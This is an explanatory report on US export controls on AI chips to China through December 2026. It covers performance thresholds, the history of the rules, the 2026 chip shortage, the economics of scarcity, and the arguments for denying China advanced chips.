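# Compute scarcity and whether export controls on AI chips work

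## AI chips and the rules on exporting them, 2022 to December 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict sales to China of AI chips (the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models) and the machines that make them. A firm that wants to ship a listed product to a listed country must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, and BIS can refuse. Under the foreign direct product rules, firms outside the United States, such as chipmakers in Taiwan, must also apply if they make their goods with American technology or software.

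Two administrations have tightened, loosened and redrawn these rules roughly once a year, and people who study them still disagree about whether they work. Some would refuse China every advanced chip. Others expect buyers with enough money to get the chips regardless of the rules. A third camp, whose view shaped US policy in early 2026, would sell China older chips under licence. Much of the disagreement is about how much computing power, or compute, China has and how much it would have had without the rules.

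### What an AI chip does, and who makes it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with the user's input. Nearly all of this work is multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results. An ordinary processor does a modest number of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip, or accelerator, has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. The best-known AI chips were developed from graphics cards, because drawing a picture on a screen requires the same kind of parallel arithmetic.

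Training a model means adjusting its parameters over and over until its predictions improve. Engineers estimate the number of operations this takes as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022 and has become the industry's standard for comparison, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. If a training run gets 40 per cent of that peak, one H100 would need about 2,900 years. Sixteen thousand of them would need a little over two months, provided that they can exchange results fast enough to work as a single machine.

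Answering one question with a finished model takes far less arithmetic than training it, but a popular service answers millions a day, and memory becomes the difficulty. At one byte per parameter, the same model fills 400 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a company needs at least five chips to hold one copy. The chips have to read the parameters again for each new token, so the speed of the answer often depends more on how fast they can read memory than on how fast they can multiply.

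Very few companies can make AI chips or the memory and machines they require. Nvidia, in California, designs its chips but owns no factory for them, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates them. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. The processor shares a package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked so that data can reach the processor quickly enough. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all HBM. Nvidia's rivals in chip design include AMD and Google in the United States and Huawei in China, but the American designers rely on much the same suppliers. American export controls have force because almost every step depends on a few firms in the United States or in places friendly to it.

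### How the rules measure a chip

To restrict fast chips, an official needs a definition of fast. The American rules use total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out as a formula:

TPP = 2 × (peak trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a factor of two because manufacturers count this as two operations on their data sheets. In practice, TPP is therefore the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length. For the H100 at 16 bits, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion operations a second, so the result is about the same. Where the bit lengths give different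 results, the highest one counts. The limit that has mattered most since 2022 is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. The H100's TPP is more than three times that limit.

Researchers add up a country's chips in a related unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by an H100's. For most current chips this is close to the TPP divided by 15,800, so the 4,800 limit corresponds to about 0.3 H100e.

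The H100-equivalent (H100e) makes very different chips comparable, but it leaves out memory, the speed of the links between chips, and the quality of the software programmers need to get near a chip's peak speed. These omissions can matter a lot, as two chips that Nvidia has sold to China show. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, yet it reads its memory at about 4 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the H100, so it is much more useful for answering users' questions than its rating suggests. The H200 counts as exactly one H100e because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of faster memory, compared with the H100's 80. A national total in H100-equivalents is best read as a rough measure of raw arithmetic capacity, and it is a better guide to training than to everyday use.

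### The rules, year by year

| Date | What the US government did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required a licence for chips that are both fast (4,800) and quick to link (600 gigabytes a second), and for advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which have slower links |
| October 2023 | Dropped the link limit and added limits on TPP and performance density | A800 and H800 sales end; Nvidia designs the H20 |
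| December 2024 | Extended the controls to HBM | Chinese chip designers lose their legal supply of the best foreign memory |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with licences worldwide | None in practice: Washington never enforced it |
| April to August 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, then agreed to grant it | H20 sales stop, then become legal again |
| January 2026 | Began to judge H200-class chips case by case | A legal route opens for chips far above the 4,800 limit |
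| November 2026 | Required a licence for chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese-owned firms | Renting abroad becomes harder above roughly 760 H100e |
| December 2026 | Leaders in Congress agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill | None yet: on 4 December Congress had still to pass it |

The first restrictions came in late August 2022, when Nvidia and AMD received letters notifying them of new licence requirements for shipments to China (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls*, 2022). The general rule followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security later said it had given industry so little time to prepare because a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

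The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two limits, and an exporter needed a licence only for a chip that reached both. The first was a score of 4,800 on a measure the Bureau then called "bits x TOPS" and has since renamed TPP. The second was a link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, only just reached both, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The Bureau applied a "presumption of denial" to most applications for chips above the limits, meaning that it would refuse unless the applicant gave it a reason not to.

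The controls applied only to chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to get under only one. It slowed the A100's link to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result to China as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. Chinese customers lost some speed when they joined thousands of chips for a large training run, but each chip could still do the arithmetic that AI models need at almost full speed. For about a year, the controls therefore barely restricted arithmetic speed, which was their main target.

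A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged as much. It had learned, it wrote, that chips outside the first rule could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it dropped the link limit. From then on a data-centre chip fell under the strictest control if its TPP was 4,800 or more, whatever its links. To stop buyers from simply ordering a larger number of smaller chips, the Bureau added a measure called performance density, the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now came under the same control if its density was 5.92 or more. Below that lay a second band, which took in chips with

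- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

For this band an exporter could use an exception to the licence requirement, but had to notify the Bureau before shipping to China.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which it designed to fall just outside both bands. The chip does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its area is 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. The limits did reduce speed substantially this time, since an H20 has less than a sixth of the arithmetic speed of an H800. But they did not cover memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 plenty of it.

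In the same rule, the Bureau extended the licence requirement to several dozen countries besides China. It had found Chinese firms buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad, and it worried about diversion through third countries. These concerns involve two practices that recur in later arguments. Smuggling means moving controlled chips into China in breach of US rules, and remote access means renting the use of chips that stay in a data centre outside China. Late in 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls from finished chips to one of their components, HBM.

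The most ambitious measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, was never enforced. The Biden administration issued it in its last week in office, and it would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. Close allies would have had largely free access. Most other countries would have faced caps on volume, with exceptions for small orders and for data-centre operators that the Bureau had vetted, and China would have stayed shut out. The rule also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models, on the reasoning that a rival who can copy a finished model does not need the chips that trained it. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), the purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while letting countries that accepted security conditions get the best models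 and large clusters of chips. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the Bureau formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Policy towards China itself then tightened before loosening again. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 too, although the chip met every published limit, and sales stopped. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August it began to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further. Exporters still need a licence for any chip above the TPP limit of 4,800, but for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth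 below 6,500 gigabytes a second, the rule replaced the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review, subject to a list of conditions. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, falls within these limits.

By the end of 2026, US policy was moving back toward tighter controls. A rule on remote access, described in detail in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Its threshold is 12 million TPP of rented compute, counted across linked sites. Two weeks later, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed had agreed to attach three bills to the defence package: the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales, the Match Act on chipmaking equipment and the Chip Security Act on tracking chips after export.

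### What officials have wanted from the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security has most often stated a military goal for the controls. In its 2022 rule, it listed nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and battlefield planning among the uses it wanted to hinder, along with the surveillance of Chinese citizens. The Bureau restricted sales to the whole country because, it argued, a ban on sales to the army and its suppliers would no longer be enough. China has a policy of merging its civilian and defence industries, which makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in weapons. As a result, controls that depend on the seller knowing the end use had become less effective.

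In a speech in September 2022, three weeks before the first rule came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. The older policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies, which he called inadequate. Under this broader goal, a civilian chatbot company in Hangzhou is a proper target even if the Chinese military never uses its product.

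By October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security had also begun to write about frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. It reasoned that these models could speed up military decisions and improve weapons, and that developers need advanced chips to train them, so it now wanted its export controls to cover any chip useful for that training. It also sought to avoid undercutting American technology leadership or interfering unduly with trade.

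The aim in January 2026 was more modest. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote of maintaining "technological superiority" and attached conditions to H200 sales that were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A lead of any size would satisfy that aim. Sullivan's standard would rule out most of the sales that the new policy allows, so two officials who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether the same shipment of H200s was a success or a failure.

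*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that runs a working group on these controls, says the US has not yet settled what outcome it wants or how to measure success. Three tests cover most of the dispute between the two sides, but none of them suits the military goal well. A weapons laboratory may need only a few hundred chips, too few to show up in any national estimate, and outsiders rarely learn what it does with them.

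The easiest test to state is whether the controls leave China with less compute than it would have had without them, counting the chips it buys legally, smuggles, rents abroad and makes itself. Year-to-year growth in China's total does not show whether the controls pass this test, because the total would have grown anyway. The compute gap, the ratio of the compute available to the United States to that available to China, is easier to estimate, but it also reflects how much American companies choose to spend.

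Judged by the goal of slowing frontier AI, the controls work if Chinese developers produce worse models than they otherwise would, or equally good ones later. The controls can reduce the supply of chips without having this effect, because engineers who are short of chips may find ways to train with fewer. A lag would not prove that the controls caused it, since Chinese developers might trail because they lack money or experienced staff.

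Export controls could hold China back for two years but also push it into building a chip industry it would not otherwise have built. Such controls could pass the other two tests in 2026 and still fail the test of a lasting lead in 2035. How much that matters depends on when one expects the decisive years of AI development to fall, and the officials who wrote the rules have said very little about that.

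## Absolute and relative scarcity, and the chip shortage of 2026

When the United States blocks a sale of AI chips to China, the maker can sell the same chips to an American firm or make fewer of them. The choice depends on how scarce chips are and how soon anyone can produce more. In 2026 chipmakers were working near full capacity, and supporters of the controls argued that every chip sold to China was one fewer for American companies. The economic distinction between absolute and relative scarcity helps in judging that claim.

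### What economists mean by scarcity

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Lionel Robbins gave the best-known definition of economics, which he said studies "human behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". A silicon wafer fits this definition because a factory can use it for AI chips or for phone processors. Robbins excluded goods that offer no choice. He wrote that manna from heaven may have been scarce, but it had no economic side if people could neither trade it nor keep it for later. Baumgärtner, Becker and colleagues (2004) quote both passages in *Relative and absolute scarcity of nature* and conclude that economists study only relative scarcity, which means that people can get more of a good by giving up something else.

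In *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), a study of natural resources in the United States, Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse traced two ideas of scarcity to the early nineteenth century. Barbier (2020) quotes the passage in *From Limits to Growth to Planetary Boundaries*. In the version they took from Thomas Malthus, the stock of farmland is fixed. Scarcity has little effect until farmers are using all of it, and then each extra worker adds less food than the one before. In David Ricardo's version, land varies in quality and farmers use the best first, so costs start rising early and keep rising.

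The two versions differ in how much warning people get. Ricardo's farmers see prices rise year after year and have time to look for substitutes. Barbier explains that under a Malthusian limit, prices may barely move until the limit is reached, and then costs can rise sharply before anyone has prepared. Barnett and Morse looked for signs of either kind of scarcity in American data from 1870 to 1958 by measuring the labour and capital needed to extract a unit of various raw materials. They found little evidence that resources were becoming scarcer, which they credited to people's skill at finding substitutes. Most economists have since treated resource shortages as relative.

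Herman Daly, one of the dissenters, distinguished relative from absolute scarcity in *Steady-State Economics versus Growthmania* (Daly 1974). Relative scarcity is the scarcity of one resource compared with another, or with a poorer grade of the same one. Prices deal with it "admirably", because a higher price gives buyers a reason to switch. Absolute scarcity is the scarcity of resources in general. Prices do little to relieve it, because they cannot all rise relative to one another. By this definition a chip shortage can never be absolute, however severe, because chips are only one good among many.

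Baumgärtner and colleagues call a single good absolutely scarce when it meets an elementary need, has no substitute and nobody can produce more of it. Their example is bread in a besieged town. In peacetime, bread is scarce only in the sense that flour, labour and fuel have other uses, and bakers will bake more if they are offered more money. Once the besieged town runs out of flour, bakers can't make more bread at any price, and other goods, such as a music CD, can't replace it for someone who is starving.

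People don't need AI chips to survive, so a definition of absolute scarcity for chips has to leave out the condition about elementary needs. A chip shortage is then absolute if neither a higher price nor a substitute can relieve it within the period considered, and relative if either can.

The period matters because the same good can pass from one kind of scarcity to the other. Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that bread may be only relatively scarce in the first weeks of a siege and become absolutely scarce later. Technical progress can turn absolute scarcity into relative scarcity, as it did when surgeons learned to transplant hearts. Place matters too, since bread may be unobtainable inside the walls but plentiful a few miles away. A government that bans exports to one country is trying to create this kind of local scarcity, as a besieging army does.

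Economists measure where a good stands between the extremes by its elasticity of supply:

elasticity of supply = (percentage change in output) ÷ (percentage change in price)

If the price of a chip doubles and makers produce 5 per cent more chips, the elasticity of supply is 0.05, and supply is close to fixed. If they double output, the elasticity is 1. Elasticity is nearly always higher over longer periods, because a factory owner can add a night shift within weeks but needs years to add a factory.

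### Why higher prices brought few extra chips in 2026

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes the shortage in detail. According to CNAS, AI companies that wanted more compute in 2024 and 2025 most often lacked electricity for their data centres, but by early 2026 they lacked chips.

TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Its 3-nanometre production lines make the newest AI processors, including Google's latest and Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. In early 2025 TSMC was using about 70 per cent of its 3-nanometre capacity. Since late 2025 it has used nearly 100 per cent, and at times more, by putting off maintenance and running its machines harder than planned. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand was about three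 times what the company could produce. Customers have booked all its capacity for the next generation, 2 nanometres, through 2028, and all of a planned factory in Arizona on which work has not begun.

More spending cannot end the shortage quickly, because a new chip factory, or fab, takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer. This is largely because of its clean rooms, where a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. Output in 2026 therefore depended on what a few companies had decided to spend in 2023 and 2024, and in those years TSMC and the big memory makers spent less than they had in 2022. They had reason to be cautious, because customers had ordered the same chips from several suppliers at once during the pandemic shortage, and manufacturers who treated all those orders as real demand built too much. Repeated cycles like this have reduced the number of significant memory makers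 from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI was real.

Memory is also in short supply. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so switching a production line to HBM greatly reduces the supply of ordinary memory. Some memory prices rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025, and analysts expected the higher prices to shrink the world market for personal computers by 11 per cent and the smartphone market by 13 per cent in 2026. Long contracts tie up much of the capacity for both memory and processors. According to CNAS, this has made additional capacity "unavailable at any price", which is nearly the definition of absolute scarcity.

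Much of the evidence in the CNAS study consists of remarks by executives. A chip designer benefits from telling investors that demand is enormous, and the head of an AI company benefits if suppliers believe him and build more factories. CNAS itself argues for keeping chips from China, a policy that a severe shortage helps to justify. Rental prices are harder to influence with such statements. The rent on an old chip normally falls as better ones come out, but in spring 2026 an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, which suggests that customers had trouble getting anything better. An index for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from about $4.40 an hour in January to just over $5 in the middle of March.

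The shortage followed the pattern that Barnett and Morse associated with Malthus. For years AI companies were small customers of a large industry. When they wanted more wafers, they outbid smartphone makers, and when they wanted more memory, they bought a larger share of existing output. The total supply was growing slowly, but it looked elastic to them because they could keep increasing their share. They therefore had little warning before they reached the capacity of whole production lines.

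AI chip companies can still outbid some other buyers for manufacturing capacity. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study from the Institute for Progress in Washington, cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI would use about 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. Nvidia was reportedly planning to cut production of some graphics cards for video games by 30 to 40 per cent and put the memory into AI chips. The supply of AI chips is thus a little more elastic than the supply of wafers, because wafers and memory can still be diverted from other products. But TSMC limits this by reserving capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when that means accepting a lower price.

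### Relief over several years, and the signs so far

Advanced packaging, an earlier bottleneck, shows how this kind of scarcity passes. TSMC packages an AI chip by mounting the processor and its memory on a shared base, and in 2023 this step limited the supply of AI chips. TSMC expanded its packaging lines, and by early 2026 SemiAnalysis was calling them "tight but easing". They were still tight enough that analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million chips to three million. By then the limit was mostly a question of cost and planning, whereas in 2023 no customer could have paid to get around it.

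The same should happen with wafers and memory, only more slowly. TSMC was expected to raise its 3-nanometre output to between 140,000 and 200,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which according to IFP would still leave it well short of demand. Samsung planned to add nearly 50 per cent to its HBM capacity in the same period, but it has only about a fifth of the market, so this would increase the world total by around 10 per cent. SK Hynix and Micron, which have most of the rest, do not expect their new factories to reach mass production before 2027. Wei told investors in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027, while the head of SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030.

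Buyers can also find substitutes if they have a few years. A company can design its own chip around parts that are easier to get, and engineers can write algorithms that need less computation for the same result. CNAS notes that growth in what people want to do with AI has so far outweighed such savings. A relatively scarce good can stay expensive for a long time if demand keeps growing.

The shortage showed little sign of ending by late 2026. *AI chips*, a set of databases and reports from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, states in an overview updated on 18 November that demand "continues to outstrip supply". Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months.

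A nearly fixed supply can still grow in this way, because "fixed" in the economist's sense means only that a higher price today does not make supply grow any faster this year. Sales rose in 2026 because factories ordered years earlier came into use, because wafers went to AI chips instead of other products, and because each new design yielded more computing power per wafer. Google's chips, which Broadcom ships and helps to design, show the effect of design. Epoch AI estimates that between the second and third quarters of 2026 the number shipped rose by about 65 per cent to roughly 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled to two million H100-equivalents, so the average chip was about a fifth more powerful than in the quarter before.

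Rents are a better guide than sales figures to whether the shortage has eased, since demand may have grown as fast as sales. When supply catches up, the rent on an old chip should start to fall again, as it used to.

### One hundred chips and two buyers

An example with invented numbers shows what a ban does under each kind of scarcity. Suppose the world makes 100 identical chips a year, and all the buyers are American or Chinese. At a price of P thousand dollars a chip, the Americans want 130 − 2P chips and the Chinese want 70 − 2P. Total demand is 200 − 4P, which equals the supply of 100 when P is 25. At $25,000 a chip, the Americans buy 80 and the Chinese buy 20.

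Now the American government bars the Chinese buyers, and no chips are smuggled. If the factories cannot change their output, the price has to fall until the Americans want all 100 chips. That happens when 130 − 2P = 100, at a price of $15,000. The Americans get every chip the Chinese lost, and they pay less for the 80 they were already buying.

Suppose instead that the makers can adjust their output and supply 50 + 2P chips. At $25,000 they also supply 100, so the starting point is the same, and the elasticity of supply there is 0.5. After the ban, the price falls to $20,000, where 130 − 2P = 50 + 2P. The makers now produce 90 chips, and the Americans buy them all. Of the 20 chips that China loses, ten go to American buyers, and the makers stop producing the other ten. If supply is perfectly elastic, so that makers will produce any number at $25,000 and none for less, the Americans gain no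 chips and pay the same price.

| | Price | American buyers | Chinese buyers | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | $25,000 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Ban, output fixed | $15,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ban, elasticity of 0.5 | $20,000 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Ban, perfectly elastic supply | $25,000 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

A short formula covers all three bans. Let a be the number of extra chips American buyers take when the price falls by $1,000, and s the number by which makers cut output for the same fall. The share of China's lost chips that ends up in American hands is

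a ÷ (a + s)

If a is 2, the share is 1 when s is 0 and one half when s is 2, and it approaches 0 as s grows. The formula also gives the American loss when a ban is lifted. The claim that "every chip sold to China is one fewer for American firms" is true when output is fixed (s is 0).

It also requires that a be greater than 0. If American companies have no electricity for more chips, or do not want that model, they will not buy the chips even at a lower price, and the chips will stay in a warehouse. The power shortage of 2024 and 2025 was a reason to doubt the claim in those years, and Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025.

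The example simplifies how chipmakers set prices. TSMC charges less than the market would bear, and its customers wait in a queue. If a Chinese order drops out and output is fixed, the American buyers behind it move up and get the chips, but the price may hardly fall. An extra buyer can still push prices up. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) noted that, with supply so tight, Chinese orders would compete directly with existing customers' orders and could let Nvidia raise its prices enough to cover the 25 per cent surcharge that Washington had attached to the sales.

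In the example, the seller loses the most revenue from a ban when output is fixed. It sells the same 100 chips for $1.5 million instead of $2.5 million. Nvidia would have a strong commercial reason to oppose a ban even in a year when it could sell every chip it made to other buyers.

The "one fewer" claim also matters less for the compute gap between the two countries than it may seem. Suppose American buyers have 90 chips and Chinese buyers have ten, a ratio of nine to one. If ten chips go to Chinese buyers instead of American ones, the ratio drops to four to one. If factories make ten extra chips for China and the Americans keep their 90, it drops to 4.5 to one. Nearly all of the change comes from China's gain, because China started with so few chips. Someone worried mainly about the gap therefore has almost as much reason to oppose the sale when supply is elastic as when it is fixed. The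 claim matters more for whether American companies can train and run the models they want.

### Is a chip sold to China one fewer for American firms?

CNAS makes the claim with little qualification and extends it to older chips like the H200, arguing that they use the same limited manufacturing capacity as the newest ones. The GAIN AI Act, an earlier bill in Congress meant to put American buyers first, was based on similar reasoning. The IFP study is a more useful test because it separates chips Nvidia has in stock from chips it has yet to make.

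IFP found only weak public evidence that selling the existing stock to China would take chips from American buyers. Nvidia reportedly held 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Its recorded sales of H100s and H200s outside China had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers moved to Blackwell. In the formula, a was close to 0 for the H200 at the going price.

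Rental prices, however, suggest that H200s were still in demand. The typical rent of an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, and Nvidia said that the chips already installed were fully in use. A likely explanation is that companies with limited space and power prefer to install the best chips, but will still rent H200s that others have already installed. Some American firms might also have bought H200s at the $27,000 that Nvidia was reportedly asking of Chinese customers, since online prices in the United States ran from about $30,000 to $34,000. Large buyers negotiate private discounts, though, and may already have been able to pay less than $27,000.

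The evidence on new production is much stronger. IFP asks whether the H200 shares parts or machines with the chips American firms want, whether those are in short supply, and whether they would otherwise go to American orders. TSMC says its 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre processes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools. The H200 and the B200 also use the same kind of memory stack. All of these inputs were sold out for at least the first half of 2026, and some customers were offering double the normal price for wafers. About three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so most of any freed capacity would probably serve American orders, though some would go elsewhere.

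IFP estimates how much compute American buyers lose when memory goes into H200s for China instead of B200s. An H200 needs six stacks of memory and a B200 needs eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. American buyers would lose fewer chips than China gains but more compute, because a B200 is more than twice as fast as an H200. The 100,000 H200s amount to 100,000 H100-equivalents, while the 75,000 B200s would have amounted to about 170,000. Each H200 made for China could thus deprive American customers of 1.7 times the computing power that China receives.

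IFP presents these figures as a maximum. They rest on the strong assumptions that the supply of this memory is fixed and that memory is what limits B200 production. If wafers or packaging are the scarce part instead, the exchange rate will be different. Nvidia must also have customers for the extra B200s, as it plainly did in early 2026.

Events in March 2026 came close to testing the two-buyer example. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, and Nvidia restarted production, making about 250,000 between early January and early March. But the Chinese government had not yet approved the imports. Nvidia then stopped making H200s and moved its TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, according to two people familiar with the matter cited by the Financial Times, whose report Asia Times relayed. CNAS quotes one person familiar with the decision as saying, "Nvidia has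 to move on to what it can achieve with certainty." One buyer had in effect dropped out, and the capacity went to chips for which OpenAI, Google and other American firms had confirmed orders.

CNAS and IFP both treat the shift as direct evidence of a trade-off, and it is hard to read it any other way, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the trade-off is. Vera Rubin uses a newer kind of memory and a newer TSMC process than the H200, so the parts for one cannot simply go into the other. TSMC has to convert machines, and the memory makers have to change what they produce, which can take months. The halt was also brief. In mid-March Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that approvals had come through from China and that H200 production would restart. A pause of a few weeks may have added few Vera Rubin chips to the total.

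At the end of December 2025, when Nvidia's talks with TSMC about making more H200s became public, an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that licensed sales to China would have "no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States" (quoted by Fintool, a financial research service). That is plausible for the 700,000 chips then in stock, but for newly made chips it is hard to reconcile with what Nvidia did in March.

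Nvidia's statement could be true even for new chips. IFP considers whether Nvidia might get extra capacity from TSMC for its Chinese orders and leave its existing allotment alone, so that its American customers still receive everything they were promised. But TSMC is full, so the extra wafers would have to come from another designer. If Broadcom lost them, Google would get fewer of its own AI chips, and so would companies that rent them, such as Anthropic. If Apple lost them, phone buyers would be affected. Nvidia's statement covers only its own customers, whereas the claim Nvidia was answering covers American firms as a whole.

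The government's licence rule of January 2026 requires an exporter to certify that its sales to China will not divert factory capacity from American users. CNAS doubts that any company could credibly certify this while all AI chips draw on the same pool of factory capacity. IFP points out that an applicant cannot know what TSMC would otherwise have done with the wafers, and suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security ask TSMC.

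The claim is weaker over longer periods. CNAS accepts that market forces will eventually raise supply to meet demand, and Chinese orders are part of that demand. If TSMC and the memory makers expect to sell to China for years, they have a reason to build more, and some of the chips China buys in 2029 will be ones nobody would otherwise have made. In the example, this means output is no longer fixed but has an elasticity of 0.5, so each chip sold to China reduces American buyers' supply by only half a chip.

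How much capacity manufacturers add depends on whether they trust that orders will continue, and TSMC already favours steady buyers. Chinese orders for American chips have stopped and started several times since 2022 as the American and Chinese governments changed their policies. A manufacturer planning a factory that will open in three years would be unwise to count on Chinese orders, so these orders probably add less to future capacity than American orders of the same size would.

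## The case for denying China advanced chips

Supporters of denial, the policy of refusing China every AI chip above a performance limit, would be glad to see American companies get the chips that China loses, but their case doesn't depend on it. Their main concern is the compute gap. The argument has five steps, here in its holders' words:

1. Compute is a main input to AI progress. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published in September 2025, calls it "a major bottleneck for AI".
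2. A few firms in the United States and allied countries control its production, so governments can restrict it. In IAPS's phrase, access to compute "can be meaningfully, albeit not perfectly, controlled".
3. China cannot replace those firms soon. Chris McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's and thinks it "virtually impossible for Huawei to close this gap".
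4. Withholding chips therefore preserves the compute gap. David Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, said that the American advantage "will last only if U.S. and allied policy preserves it".
5. The compute gap preserves a lead in AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company, puts it this way: "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage, and from there into a durable lead".

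The argument also assumes that an American lead is better than parity or a Chinese lead. Anthropic defends this by pointing out that authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may remove that need. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei writes that the goal is to keep China from military dominance, not to deny it the medical and economic benefits of AI. But the same chips serve both purposes, so the controls can't restrict one without restricting the other.

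Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which has money at stake. Its Claude models compete with Chinese ones, and in the future it recommends, Chinese AI firms would compete for hardly any customers outside a few autocracies. Anthropic also rents chips, and a ban removes rival bidders for them. Outsiders can check most of the company's claims about hardware, which come from published estimates, but are less able to check its reports of Chinese misuse of its models.

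### The comparison with oil and steel

IAPS compares compute with oil and steelmaking capacity in the twentieth century because it considers all three scarce, concentrated in few hands, possible to control, and valuable to both the economy and the military. During the Second World War, a lack of oil limited Germany and, after the American embargo of 1941, Japan. Advanced chips have even fewer producers today than oil had then. By "scarce" IAPS means that demand far exceeds supply, and it notes that Nvidia's best chip costs three times as much after inflation as its counterpart did five years earlier. This scarcity is relative in most years, although the 2026 shortage came close to absolute scarcity.

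Comparing chips to oil is more useful for understanding who controls the supply than how fast an embargo hurts. Oil can be burned only once, so a country with no wells can calculate how many months its reserves will last. Japan in 1941 had enough for 18 to 24 months of normal use, according to BloombergQuint's *Japan's Path to World War II Shows Risks of Trump's Huawei Ban*. Chips work for years, so a ban leaves China with the chips it already has and only slows the growth of its stock. The ban therefore hurts in proportion to how fast everyone else's stock is growing.

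Chips are more like steel mills than oil in this respect, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a similar comparison. A manufacturer with one production line can make a flagship product as good as that of a rival with ten, but it can't make as many, pays more per unit, and has no spare line for trying something new.

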